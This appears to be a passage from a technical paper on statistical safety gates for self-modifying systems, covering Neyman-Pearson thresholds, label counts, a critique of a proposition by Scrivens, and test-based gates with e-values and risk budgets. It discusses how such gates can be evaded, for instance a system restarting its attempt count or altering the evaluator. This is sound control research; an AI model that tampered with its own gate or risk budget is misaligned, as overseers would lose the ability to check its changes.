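A designer can lower a gate's false acceptance rate δ by making the gate reject more mutations, without improving its classifier. Most classifiers compute a score for each mutation, and the gate accepts the mutation if its score is above a threshold. When unsafe examples are scarce, it is hard to find a threshold that keeps δ below its target and to get evidence that it does.

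### Holding false acceptance below a target

The goal of Neyman-Pearson classification is to find the gate with the highest TPR among all gates with δ at or below a chosen level. If the designer knows the distributions of safe and unsafe mutations, the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives this gate. A designer who has only samples must estimate δ, and the estimate may be too low.

The obvious method is to pick the lowest threshold at which the gate accepts no more than the target share of the unsafe examples. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this with a 5% target on 1,000 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 points from two bell curves two standard deviations apart. Only about half of the resulting gates had a true false acceptance rate below 5%, because the rate measured on a sample varies by chance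 and is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it. Cross-validation, which averages the estimate over several parts of the data, did no better.

The estimate becomes over-optimistic if the same examples also train the classifier, because training favours classifiers that happen to do well on them. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, traces the excess errors of standard methods to this over-optimism. Huang also points out that a trained gate that approaches the best rule as its data grows can't be guaranteed to meet the constraint on a finite sample. The best rule usually has a δ exactly at the limit, so a gate close to it will sometimes exceed the limit, and the designer can only control how often that happens.

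### The order-statistic threshold

Tong and colleagues hold back m⁻ unsafe examples from training and score them with the trained classifier. The designer sets the threshold at one of these scores, so that the gate accepts only the r held-back examples that score higher. The designer must therefore choose r.

Let q be the score that exactly a share δ of all unsafe mutations exceed. The gate misses its target only if its threshold is below q, in which case at most r of the held-out scores are above q. Each held-out score is above q with probability δ, so

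P(gate misses its target) ≤ Σ C(m⁻, j) · δʲ · (1 − δ)^(m⁻ − j), summed over j from 0 to r

where C(m⁻, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of m⁻. The designer takes the largest r that keeps this sum at or below η, the allowed chance of failure. (Earlier, η was the limit in strict overlap.) With 500 held-out examples, a target of 5% and η = 0.05, the gate may accept 16 of them, whereas the obvious method would let it accept 25.

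The bound holds for any classifier, any number of features and any shape of the two distributions. The guarantee on δ is therefore the same for a bad classifier as for a good one, but a bad classifier has to reject more safe mutations to meet it. Tong and colleagues note that more training data improves the TPR but does not change the control of δ.

More held-out examples also improve the TPR, because they let the designer leave a smaller safety margin. The table shows this for a target of δ = 1% and η = 0.05, when the scores follow bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart.

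| Held-out unsafe examples | Number the gate may accept | Average δ | Average TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 8.2% |
| No limit | 1% of them | 1% | 9.2% |

In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the method to multi-dimensional arrays and show that the shortfall in TPR approaches zero as the sample grows.

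### The smallest sample that can certify a target

The strictest threshold the method offers is the highest held-out score, which corresponds to r = 0. The sum then has a single term, (1 − δ)^(m⁻), and this is at most η only if

m⁻ ≥ ln η / ln(1 − δ)

At 95% confidence, certifying a target of δ = 0.01 takes 299 unsafe examples, and a target of 0.001 takes 2,995. With fewer examples, the method cannot certify the target because, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes, if using the highest score as the threshold can't provide the guarantee, no lower score can.

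For small δ, (1 − δ)^(m⁻) is close to e^(−δm⁻), and 5% is close to e^(−3), so the designer needs about 3/δ unsafe examples. Conversely, if a gate accepts none of m⁻ fresh unsafe examples, its false acceptance rate is at most about 3/m⁻ with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule applies to a single gate that the designer fixed before looking at the held-out examples. If the designer tests ten gates on the same examples and keeps the one that accepts the most safe mutations, each test may have only a tenth of the allowed chance of failure, which raises the minimum for δ = 0.01 from 299 to 528.

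Huang distinguishes between controlling the error with high probability and controlling it on average over possible samples. The second guarantee is weaker but takes about a third as many examples. If the threshold is the highest held-out score, a new unsafe mutation passes only if it outscores all m⁻ held-out unsafe ones. By symmetry, the probability of this is 1/(m⁻ + 1), or 1% for 99 examples. Control on average is enough for a run's risk budget, but the designer may still get an unlucky threshold with a much higher δ and use it for many steps.

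| Target δ | Control on average | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

These figures count only unsafe examples. For the robot, 81% of proposals are unsafe, so collecting 2,995 unsafe examples takes about 3,700 oracle calls, or 25 minutes. If only one proposal in a thousand were unsafe, collecting the same number with the same oracle would take two weeks.

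A shortage of harmful examples limits the method in practice. Tong and colleagues applied it to data on mass killings by states, in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. Holding out half of the 60 gives 30 examples, too few to certify a miss rate below 7.4% at 90% confidence. For their best classifier, they suggest a miss rate limit of 20% if analysts want to keep the false alarm rate at or below 40%.

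A designer could use fewer examples by assuming that the unsafe scores follow a particular distribution, such as a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. Thirty examples are then enough to estimate the mean and set a threshold for a δ of one in a million, about 5.05 standard deviations above the estimated mean. But if the scores actually follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the gate accepts about 390 unsafe mutations in a million. Nobody could detect this error from 30 examples, because they almost never include scores that far into the tail.

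The order-statistic method doesn't assume a particular distribution shape, but it does assume that the held-out examples are drawn independently from the distribution of future unsafe mutations. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) proves bounds on both error rates for a learner that combines examples from an older source and the current one.

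### How fast the true positive rate improves

Since the constraint fixes δ, only the TPR remains to be learned. The excess error is how far the gate's TPR falls below that of the best gate in the family that meets the constraint. *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2024) determines how fast this gap can shrink in the worst case. It first considers a learner that knows the distribution of unsafe mutations and has m⁺ safe examples.

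The rate depends on whether the family separates three points, meaning that it contains two gates that each accept some point the other rejects, and that both reject some third point. If it does, the worst-case shortfall is of order √(d/m⁺), up to logarithmic factors. To choose between two such gates, the learner has to estimate which accepts more safe mutations, and those counts fluctuate by about √m⁺.

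If the family does not separate three points, learning is much easier. For a target δ below 1/2, any two permitted gates together accept less than all of the unsafe mutations, so there is some point that both reject. One of them must therefore accept everything the other accepts. The larger gate has at least as high a TPR, so the learner should choose the largest permitted gate, and it needs no safe examples to do so. In some cases there is no largest permitted gate, and the shortfall then shrinks as d/m⁺.

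Thresholds on a single score belong to this easy group, while every family with a VC dimension of 3 or more, including flat boundaries in two or more features, belongs to the hard group. This is a good reason to train the score first and set the threshold separately, although a poor score still limits the TPR.

Under the Neyman-Pearson criterion, the structure of the classifier family can be enough to give a worst-case rate faster than 1/√m, whereas achieving such a rate for ordinary error requires assumptions about the distribution.

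When the distribution of unsafe mutations is unknown, Kalan and Kpotufe allow the gate to exceed the target by a slack ε. Their bound requires about (d + ln(1/η))/ε² unsafe examples to estimate δ to within ε for every gate in the family. With d = 14, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1%, that is about 17 million examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

Rigollet and Tong allow no slack in the limit on accepting unsafe mutations, and they show that the safety margin this requires can make a gate reject safe mutations it could have accepted. Suppose the readings of safe and unsafe mutations are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. The designer can use a gate that rejects everything, a gate that accepts readings up to 0.05, or a weighted vote of the two, which always behaves like one of them. If the gate may accept at most 5% of unsafe mutations, the best choice accepts 5% of safe ones. A designer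 who aims for 4.9% to leave a margin has to reject everything, however many examples there are. A gate that can decide at random avoids this loss by accepting readings up to 0.05 only 98% of the time.

Their own solution replaces the count of errors by a convex loss, which changes smoothly with the weights of the vote. For a vote among M base classifiers, the shortfall, measured in that loss, is then at most of order

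√(ln M) · (1/(δ√m⁻) + 1/√m⁺)

Safe and unsafe examples enter separately here, so extra examples of one kind cannot make up for too few of the other. Because of the factor 1/δ, a target ten times lower requires a hundred times as many unsafe examples. The constants are also large. With ten base classifiers, a common choice of loss and a target of 1%, the theorem applies only when there are at least about 31 million unsafe examples. The order-statistic threshold on a finished score requires 299.

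A gate could also have a third option, such as referring a doubtful mutation to the oracle. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) measures the error rate separately for each class, counting only the cases that the classifier decides, and warns against pooling the two classes. Suppose a gate decides 1,000 cases, 990 safe and 10 unsafe, and accepts them all. Its pooled error is 1%, even though it accepted all 10 unsafe mutations.

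### Accepting only what every consistent classifier calls safe

Under stronger assumptions, a gate can have a false acceptance rate of exactly zero. In the realizable case, several classifiers may fit all the examples after training, and the perfect one is among them. A gate that accepts a mutation only when all of these classifiers classify it as safe therefore never accepts an unsafe one.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a classifier that answers only when all the classifiers consistent with the training data agree. They prove that no other rule that guarantees zero error answers more often. If a rule answers where two consistent classifiers disagree, the one it contradicts may be correct. A safety gate needs this agreement only to accept, since it can reject whenever the classifiers disagree.

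The simplest case has one feature. A mutation is safe if its reading is below a cutoff the designer doesn't know. The gate accepts readings up to the largest one seen so far in a safe example. Everything it accepts lies below the cutoff, so δ = 0. It wrongly rejects only the safe mutations with readings between that largest one and the cutoff.

With m⁺ safe examples, a new safe mutation's reading is equally likely to have any rank among all m⁺ + 1 safe readings. The gate rejects the mutation if its reading is the largest, which has probability 1/(m⁺ + 1). The share of safe mutations that the gate rejects therefore falls roughly as 1/m. With 299 safe examples, this share is at most 1% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as the rule of three. If 19% of proposals are safe, collecting 299 safe examples takes about 1,570 labels.

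Even without retraining, this gate meets both dual conditions, which is possible because absolute continuity fails here.

The cutoff gate also needs no unsafe examples. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of learning from positive examples without false positives to Natarajan (1987). The standard rule accepts the points that every classifier consistent with the safe examples labels safe. The paper restates an older theorem that this rule can learn from safe examples alone, under any distribution, exactly when the family of all finite intersections of the classifiers' safe regions has a finite VC dimension.

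Box-shaped acceptance regions meet this condition. Suppose a mutation is safe when each of k features lies within some unknown range. The gate accepts any mutation inside the smallest box that contains its m⁺ safe examples. It rejects a new safe mutation only if the value of some feature is higher or lower than in all of those examples, so on average it wrongly rejects at most 2k/(m⁺ + 1) of safe mutations. With 13 features, 2,599 safe examples reduce this bound to 1%.

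In *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, Hanneke (2015) proves that the error is of order d/m for every family in which the overlap of any two safe regions is also one of the family's safe regions. This matches the best possible worst-case rate for ordinary error when the family contains a perfect classifier, so ruling out false acceptance in these families increases the error by at most a constant factor.

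### Families where the rule accepts almost nothing

In other families, a gate needs far more examples to be certain that it accepts only safe proposals. Suppose a feature has a million equally common values, exactly one of which is unsafe. Until an unsafe example appears, any unseen value might be the unsafe one, so after 1,000 safe examples the gate accepts at most 0.1% of proposals. An ordinary learner could accept everything and be wrong on only one proposal in a million.

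For a finite family of M classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener bound the share of proposals that the rule leaves undecided, with probability at least 1 − η, by

(M · ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / m

The bound on the undecided share contains M · ln 2 where the ordinary error bound has ln M, because the proof has to cover every subset of the M classifiers that might survive training, and there are 2^M of them. With a million classifiers, guaranteeing an undecided share of 1% takes 69 million examples, while guaranteeing an ordinary error of 1% takes about 1,700. El-Yaniv and Wiener also construct families of classifiers that come within a constant factor of their bound.

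Flat boundaries can be even worse. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the safe readings lie along one arc and the unsafe readings along another, and the arcs bulge towards each other. The region that every consistent straight line classifies as safe is a polygon with its corners on the safe arc. The rest of the arc lies outside the polygon, so for each new safe point, some consistent line classifies it as unsafe. The gate therefore accepts a new safe mutation with probability zero, however many examples it has, even though the ordinary error of a straight line falls as 1/m.

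The star number of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points for which some classifier's label at any one point can be changed, by switching to another classifier in the family, without changing the labels at the others. It is 2 for a cutoff, a million for the feature with a million values, and infinite for straight lines, since a line can separate any single point on a circle from the rest. Hanneke shows that the region where consistent classifiers disagree shrinks at least as fast as the star number divided by m, up to a constant and a confidence term. An infinite star number removes this guarantee, but a gate may still work. Boxes, for example, also have an infinite star number, but the difficulty with them is proving that a mutation is unsafe, which a gate never has to do.

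Flat boundaries do better on some distributions. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the undecided share shrinks towards zero if the features follow a mixture of finitely many bell curves. Their guarantee depends on the number of examples needed to determine the set of consistent boundaries, which they bound at order (ln m)^k for m examples and k features. With 13 features and a million examples, (ln m)^13 is about 7 × 10¹⁴, so the guarantee is of no use for the robot. The gate is easy to compute. For each proposal, it checks whether a flat boundary could still fit all the examples if the proposal were unsafe, and accepts the proposal only if none could.

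### What zero false acceptance assumes

The guarantee depends on the family being right and on safe and unsafe mutations not overlapping. Suppose the readings for safe and unsafe mutations follow bell curves whose means are one standard deviation apart, with the safe mean lower. The largest of 1,000 safe readings is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the safe mean. A gate with its cutoff there would accept about 99% of unsafe mutations. A designer who collected only safe examples would not detect the mistake, whereas unsafe examples would reveal it because no cutoff would fit the data.

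A wrong family can cause the same failure without any overlap. If a narrow band of readings below the cutoff is also unsafe, the labelled examples may all fall outside it, and the gate will accept everything in the band. The robot's distance feature has a similar problem. Nearly all mutations in the classifier experiments lie at about the same distance from the original controller, and 19% of them are safe, so a gate that accepted every distance up to the largest safe one would also accept most of the unsafe mutations.

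If the assumptions hold, the zero-error rule, unlike the order-statistic threshold, keeps δ at zero even if later proposals follow a different distribution. This is because each acceptance is correct for that mutation. Only the share of safe mutations that the gate rejects may grow.

Two lines of work do not assume that a perfect classifier exists. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that, under a condition on the noise, a learner can match the best classifier in the family wherever it answers, and the region where it declines to answer shrinks as m grows. That does not make the gate safe, because the best classifier may itself accept unsafe mutations, as it does when the safe and unsafe groups follow overlapping bell curves.

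*Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning* (2014) instead compares the learner with the best classifier in the family that makes no false acceptances. The learner chooses the classifier that rejects the fewest safe examples among those that accept none of its unsafe examples. With enough examples, its false acceptances are at most a small share ε of all proposals, and it wrongly rejects at most ε more than that best classifier does. The family need not contain a perfect classifier, as long as one member accepts a useful share of safe mutations and no unsafe ones. Under absolute continuity no such member exists, since any gate with δ = 0 also has a TPR of zero.

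## Comparing the labels needed with the labels available

A designer can use a risk schedule to calculate how many labelled examples the gate needs by step t, then compare that number with how many labels the oracle has produced by then. Scrivens makes this comparison in Proposition 2 and concludes that a learned gate on a power-law schedule runs short of labels after finitely many steps. The proposition greatly overstates the number of labels needed. With a corrected count, the gate still runs short, but usually much later.

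### Proposition 2

The proposition concerns a family of classifiers with VC dimension d and a schedule δₜ ≤ c/t^p with p above 1. Scrivens states that the gate needs a training set of order at least d · t^(2p) by step t. The proof starts from a standard uniform guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − η:

true error ≤ training error + √((d · ln(2m/d) + ln(2/η)) / m)

Setting the square root equal to half the permitted error ε and solving for m gives a number of order d/ε². With ε = c/t^p, this becomes

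m = d · t^(2p) / c²

If the system gains k labels per step, it has about kt labels at step t, and the demand overtakes this supply at

t = (c²k/d)^(1/(2p − 1))

With c = 1, d = 11 and a thousand labels per step (k = 1,000), the shortage would begin at about step 4.5 for p = 2 and step 9.5 for p = 1.5.

The number of labels needed grows polynomially, although Scrivens describes "exponentially growing training sets" in the main text. For p = 2, the gate needs 10⁸ times as many labels at step 100 as at step 1. If the number doubled at every step, the factor would be about 10³⁰.

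### A sufficient number read as a necessary one

The uniform guarantee is an upper bound on the error. Once m is large enough to bring that bound below ε, the error is certainly below ε, but it may already have been below ε at a much smaller m. The proof therefore shows that this many labels is sufficient, but Scrivens presents the number as necessary.

To show that a number is necessary, one needs a lower bound on what any learner can do. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, gives one for the realizable case. To guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − η, a learner needs at least the larger of

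(d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/η)

labels, for ε up to 1/8 and η up to 1/100. Hanneke's algorithm matches this bound up to a constant factor. With d = 11 and both ε and η at 1%, the lower bound is 456 labels, whereas Scrivens's calculation gives about 6.4 million. The necessary number also grows like 1/ε, so it grows like t^p along the schedule and not like t^(2p).

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts that the best possible number of labels in the agnostic case is of order d/ε². In that case ε is only the excess over the best classifier's error τ. Proposition 2 requires the total error to fall towards zero, which can happen only if τ is also at most ε. When it is, the combined rate √(τd/m) + d/m from Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy again requires only about d/ε labels.

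The proposition also wrongly assumes that a low false acceptance rate requires a low overall error. It is false as stated, because a gate that rejects everything meets any risk schedule without any labels. A useful count has to give the number of labels needed to show that δ is below the target for a gate that accepts some mutations.

### What certifying the threshold takes

The order-statistic method needs about ln(1/η)/δ held-out unsafe examples to certify a threshold, so a schedule of c/t^p requires

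m⁻ = ln(1/η) · t^p / c

The VC dimension does not appear, because the certificate concerns one threshold on a finished score. A much smaller number of random unsafe examples can't provide a certificate, because a gate with an error rate slightly above its target would then have a probability of more than η of accepting none of them.

Let k now count only the unsafe labels gained per step. The demand overtakes the supply at

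t = (c · k / ln(1/η))^(1/(p − 1))

This is finite for every p above 1, so the shortage still occurs. With c = 1, k = 1,000 and η = 0.05, it begins near step 334 for p = 2 and near step 111,000 for p = 1.5. To keep up when p = 2, the designer would need about 6t new unsafe labels at step t, which is about 6,000 at step 1,000.

A thousand unsafe labels per step is already a generous supply. For the simulated robot, collecting them would take about 1,235 oracle calls, or more than eight minutes of computing, at every step. Some of these labels may also be needed for training. Tong and colleagues' algorithm trains the score on half of the unsafe examples and sets the threshold with the other half. With that split, the two shortages would begin earlier, at about steps 167 and 28,000.

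The choice c = 1 is also generous, since the schedule 1/t² permits a total risk of 1.64. If the total has to be 0.05, labels run short near step 10 for p = 2 and near step 41 for p = 1.5. Lowering p further delays the shortage only up to a point, because a schedule that falls more slowly needs a smaller c to keep the same total. With 1,000 unsafe labels per step, no power-law schedule with a total of 0.05 delays the shortage beyond about step 265.

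### Confidence over the whole run

The 5% chance of failure in these figures applies to each step separately. Over 1,000 steps, the designer should expect up to 50 thresholds to miss their targets. To be 95% confident that none does, the designer can divide η among the steps, just as the schedule divides the risk. The shares η/(t(t + 1)) add up to η, and they change the demand to

m⁻ = (ln(1/η) + ln(t(t + 1))) · t^p / c

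The extra term is roughly 2 ln t. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, also find a logarithmic extra term when they certify software failure rates with intervals that stay valid whenever sampling stops. For a safety gate, even a logarithmic term can make the labels run short much earlier, because when p is close to 1 the number of labels available grows only slightly more slowly than the number needed.

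If a designer only has to keep within the run's risk budget, control on average is enough. That takes about 1/δ unsafe examples, without the extra term in η.

The table shows the step at which the shortage begins when c = 1. The Proposition 2 column assumes d = 11 and 1,000 labels of any kind per step, while the other columns assume 1,000 unsafe labels per step.

| p | Proposition 2 | 95% confidence at each step | 95% confidence over the run | Control on average |
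|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 18 | 11 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 334 | 84 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 111,000 | 2,800 | 1 million |
| 1.1 | 43 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹² | 10³⁰ |

### The border at 1/t

For p = 1, the number of labels needed and the number available both grow in proportion to t, so a steady supply that is large enough at the start remains large enough. But rates that fall like 1/t have an infinite sum, so a steady supply of labels reaches exactly the border between summable and non-summable schedules.

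The overall error meets the same border. If some classifier in the family is perfect, the best uniform guarantee after t steps is of order d/(kt), where k again counts labels of both kinds. Ignoring the constant, these errors add up over N steps to about

(d/k) · ln N

With d = 11 and k = 5, the sum is about 30 after a million steps. With k = 1,000, it is only 0.15 after a million steps and reaches 0.3 only after a trillion. The sum diverges in both cases, but with the larger supply the divergence hardly matters for a run of realistic length.

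Slower rates produce a much larger total error. With the same d and k = 1,000, an error of (d/m)^(2/3) adds up to about 15 over a million steps, and an error of √(d/m) adds up to about 210. If the error falls exponentially, its sum is finite even over an endless run. For the three-valued feature from earlier, with five labels per step, the excess errors add up to at most 0.67, but the feature's irreducible error still adds 0.25 at every step.

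Bousquet and colleagues showed that no family's best universal rate lies strictly between exponential and 1/m. This rules out a best rate of 1/m², which would be fast enough for a finite sum. For cuts on a continuous feature, every learner has some fixed distribution on which its error is at least C/m for infinitely many sample sizes m, where C is a positive constant. If the error never rises as labels accumulate, it is also at least C/m at every size between m/2 and m. The errors over that range add up to at least about C/2, and there are infinitely many such ranges that don't overlap, so the sum is infinite.

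This border applies to the sum of both kinds of error. The zero-error cutoff gate described earlier also has an error of order 1/m, but its only errors are rejections of safe mutations, so its false acceptance rates add up to zero.

For a run of known length, a schedule proportional to 1/t has the practical advantage of needing only a steady supply of labels. The schedule 0.0035/t uses up a total risk of 0.05 in a million steps, and certifying it at 95% confidence per step takes about 860 new unsafe labels at every step. Dividing the same risk equally among the steps would take 60 million unsafe labels before the first step. However, the 1/t schedule leads to fewer acceptances. For equal bell curves with Δ = 1, the best gate's true positive rates add up to about 4 under the 1/t schedule and 7.6 under equal division, a loss of nearly half.

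### The 200-step simulation

Scrivens tests Proposition 2 by simulating a gate that uses logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a flat boundary. The family has d = 11, the separation Δ is 0.5, and the gate gains five labels per step for 200 steps. Scrivens reports that the gate was short of labels at every step and that its false acceptance rates added up to 41.17. He calls this sum divergent and says the result confirms the proposition.

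The shortage at all 200 steps follows from the settings, so finding it does not require training a classifier. With c = 1, the formula requires 11 labels at step 1, when the gate has five, and the requirement then grows faster than the supply. Five labels per step is admittedly very few by the corrected count too. Even if all five were unsafe, the shortage for p = 2 would begin at step 2.

The sum of 41.17 covers too few steps to show divergence, and it is weak evidence of a lack of labels. At Δ = 0.5, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe mutations, the rule with the fewest errors misclassifies 40% of them. A gate using this rule would have δ = 0.40 at every step, and its false acceptance rates would add up to 80 over the run. The simulated gate's total is about half that, presumably because its threshold was stricter or its training data had a larger share of unsafe examples. In either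 case, unlimited labels alone would not lower the sum.

An experiment in the companion paper gives an idea of how much additional labels could help. It used 50 features at the same separation and 1,000 training labels, as many as the simulated gate had gained by its last step. Scrivens reports δ = 0.418 and TPR = 0.547 for the best classifier, while the best possible rule with the same δ has a TPR of 0.615. If both groups are equally common, the trained classifier errs on about 43.6% of mutations. More labels could remove only about 3.4 percentage points of that error, because the remaining 40.1% comes from the overlap between the groups.

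The simulated gate could also have used a fixed score and set its threshold at the highest unsafe score so far. If half of its labels are unsafe, its expected false acceptance rate at step t is 1/(2.5t + 1), and these rates add up to about 2.1 over the 200 steps. By the end, the gate would accept at most about 1% of safe mutations at this separation. That rate is low because the scores of safe and unsafe mutations overlap, and more labels would not raise it.

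To isolate the effect of a label shortage, an experiment would have to vary k while holding the data fixed, lower the threshold's permitted δ along the schedule, and compare the gate's TPR with the best possible TPR at the same δ.

### Labelling only what the gate would accept

The corrected count assumes that the designer labels unsafe mutations without selecting among them. But a false acceptance requires the gate to accept a mutation, and a strict gate accepts very few. Labels for the mutations it rejects therefore provide little evidence about δ.

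Ray and Thakkar calculate how much a partial proof reduces the testing that software needs. Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about three billion random test runs without a failure. If a proof covers all inputs except a region with probability w, only that region needs testing, and the number of runs is multiplied by w. If w is one in a thousand, about three million runs are enough.

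For a safety gate, the region is the set of mutations that it accepts, and the rest need no proof because the gate rejects them. The designer can estimate w, the share of proposals that the gate accepts, by running the gate on many unlabelled mutations. The oracle then labels only accepted ones. If all of them turn out to be safe, the number needed is about

3w / (P(unsafe) · δ)

This example assumes equal bell curves with Δ = 1, equal numbers of safe and unsafe mutations, and the schedule 1/t² at step 334. A gate whose actual false acceptance rate is a tenth of its target accepts about one proposal in 25,000. Certifying the target takes roughly 27 labels, while the usual method needs 334,000 unsafe examples. In both cases, the chance that all the examples support the certificate is about 74%. Allowing for uncertainty in w raises the number of labels somewhat.

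For these bell curves, the number of labels needed grows more slowly than any power of t, so a steady supply of labels can keep up even for p = 2. The shortage at finite t is therefore unavoidable only if the designer can't generate extra proposals easily or choose which ones to label. Finding 27 accepted mutations would require generating about 670,000 unlabelled ones. That is easy when a mutation is random noise added to 240 numbers, but much harder when each proposal takes a long training run to produce.

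Scrivens's framework uses a learned gate because the oracle is too slow to consult at every step, yet the simulation's five labels per step require five oracle calls per proposal. The two assumptions are compatible if each check takes a long time but many can run in parallel. If the system can wait for a single check, it can send each proposal that passes the gate to the oracle before adopting it. In the bell-curve example, that would take one oracle call for every 25,000 proposals, and the system would never adopt an unsafe proposal.

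## Testing each change instead of predicting its safety

A learned gate classifies a new mutation by its resemblance to old ones. A designer can instead run the mutated and current systems on fresh test cases and keep the change only if the mutated system does better. Each proposal then needs its own tests, but the number of tests grows only logarithmically as the permitted error rate falls. If that rate is cut a thousandfold, a testing gate that starts with 2,400 tests per proposal needs about 2,200 more, while a learned gate needs a thousand times as many unsafe examples to certify its threshold.

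Scrivens wants to keep out mutations that the oracle labels unsafe, whereas most testing gates keep out changes that fail to raise an average score. The score is an average even when it measures safety, for instance as the share of harmful requests that a system refuses.

### Freeze, reserve, test, then commit or retain

Wu and colleagues first described their Statistical Gödel Machine in October 2025, and their 2026 revision sets out the procedure step by step. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development data. Once it has picked a candidate, it freezes the candidate, the current system, the scoring rule and the statistical test. It then opens a numbered attempt k and reserves an error level αₖ for it before seeing any results. (In Theorem 1, α was the order of the Rényi divergence. Here it is a permitted chance of error.)

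Next, the gate runs both systems on the same fresh cases and compares their scores case by case. The candidate replaces the current system only if the evidence is strong enough for level αₖ. The attempt uses up αₖ either way, even if a crash interrupts it, because a system that could restart the count would get a new risk budget each time. No proposal may change the evaluator, the access to test data or the record of the budget.

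An acceptance is false if the candidate's true average score is no higher than that of the system it replaces. A valid test keeps the chance of this at or below αₖ, whatever happened at earlier attempts. By the union bound, which also justified the risk schedule for learned gates,

P(any false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ 0.05

The attempts need not be independent, so the proposer may learn from earlier decisions. If the score measures the same thing throughout the run, there is a 95% chance that every accepted change is an improvement and the true average never falls.

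The guarantee requires fresh cases or a correction for reusing old ones. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such correction reduced the share of false acceptances from up to 20.7% to zero.

### Evidence that stays valid whenever testing stops

Stopping a test as soon as the evidence is clear saves effort. An ordinary test does not allow this, because if the gate checks the result after every case and stops at the first success, a useless change gets many chances to look good. An e-value solves this problem, and *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) explains it as a betting game.

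The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and uses only cases that either the candidate or the current system gets right, but not both. On each case, it bets half its wealth on the candidate, so a win multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the gate's expected wealth never rises above 1. The gate accepts the candidate if the gate's wealth reaches 1/α.

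Suppose a useless candidate's wealth has probability p of ever reaching 1/α, and the gate stops when it does. The expected final wealth is then at least p/α. Wealth is never negative, so by the optional stopping theorem, in the form given in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), this expectation is at most 1 under any stopping rule. Hence p ≤ α, which is Ville's inequality.

Under the schedule αₖ = 0.05/(k(k+1)), the wealth must reach 40 at attempt 1, 20 million at attempt 1,000 and 20 trillion at attempt one million. Because each win multiplies the wealth, unbroken runs of 10, 42 and 76 wins are enough to reach these thresholds.

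The size of the bet does not affect validity, but a poorly chosen size can make the gate miss real improvements. If the gate bets 20% of its wealth each time and the candidate wins 55% of cases, the logarithm of its wealth falls slightly on average. Wu and colleagues therefore also allow the gate to divide its initial wealth among several bet sizes, as long as it fixes the division beforehand.

### How many tests are enough

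Wu and colleagues calculate the sample size for a simpler test with a fixed number n of cases, each of which gives a score difference between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such results strays from its true mean. If a change is useless, its measured average exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n) with probability at most α, so the gate accepts only averages above that value. If a change has a true gain of μ, its measured average falls below μ − √(2 ln(1/β)/n) with probability at most β. The gate therefore accepts it with probability at least 1 − β whenever

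n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

The table uses a gain of ten percentage points (μ = 0.1), a 90% chance of acceptance (β = 0.1) and the same schedule as before. The last column gives the number of unsafe examples that a learned gate needs to certify the same error rate with 95% confidence.

| Attempt | Permitted error α | Tests for one change | Unsafe examples for a learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
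| 1 | 0.025 | 2,364 | 119 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6,312 | 60 million |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9,945 | 60 trillion |

A learned gate can reuse its labelled examples at every later step, whereas testing requires new tests for each change. If a labelled example takes as much work as a test, the learned gate takes less total work until about attempt 70. After 1,000 attempts, testing has used nearly 6 million tests, about a tenth of the 60 million examples the learned gate needs.

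The number of tests needed for each change grows slowly as the run gets longer, partly because the designer can improve the evidence by running more tests. A learned gate's features fix how well it can separate safe mutations from unsafe ones. In a testing gate, if the score differences have a standard deviation of 1, the average of n results separates a change with gain μ from a useless one by μ√n standard deviations. To accept half of all safe mutations with a total risk of 0.05, a learned gate needed a separation of 3.9 for a run of 1,000 steps and 5.3 for a million. With μ = 0.1, a testing gate reaches these separations with about 1,500 and 2,800 tests.

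The testing gate also gets its threshold from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes the threshold valid for every distribution of bounded results. A learned gate has to estimate from examples how high the scores of bad changes can go.

If "unsafe" means "no improvement" and changes with a gain of at least 0.1 keep appearing, a gate that follows the formula meets both dual conditions, because its error levels add up to 0.05 and it accepts at least 90% of those changes at every attempt. The earlier limit for bounded likelihood ratios does not apply, because the number of tests per attempt keeps growing.

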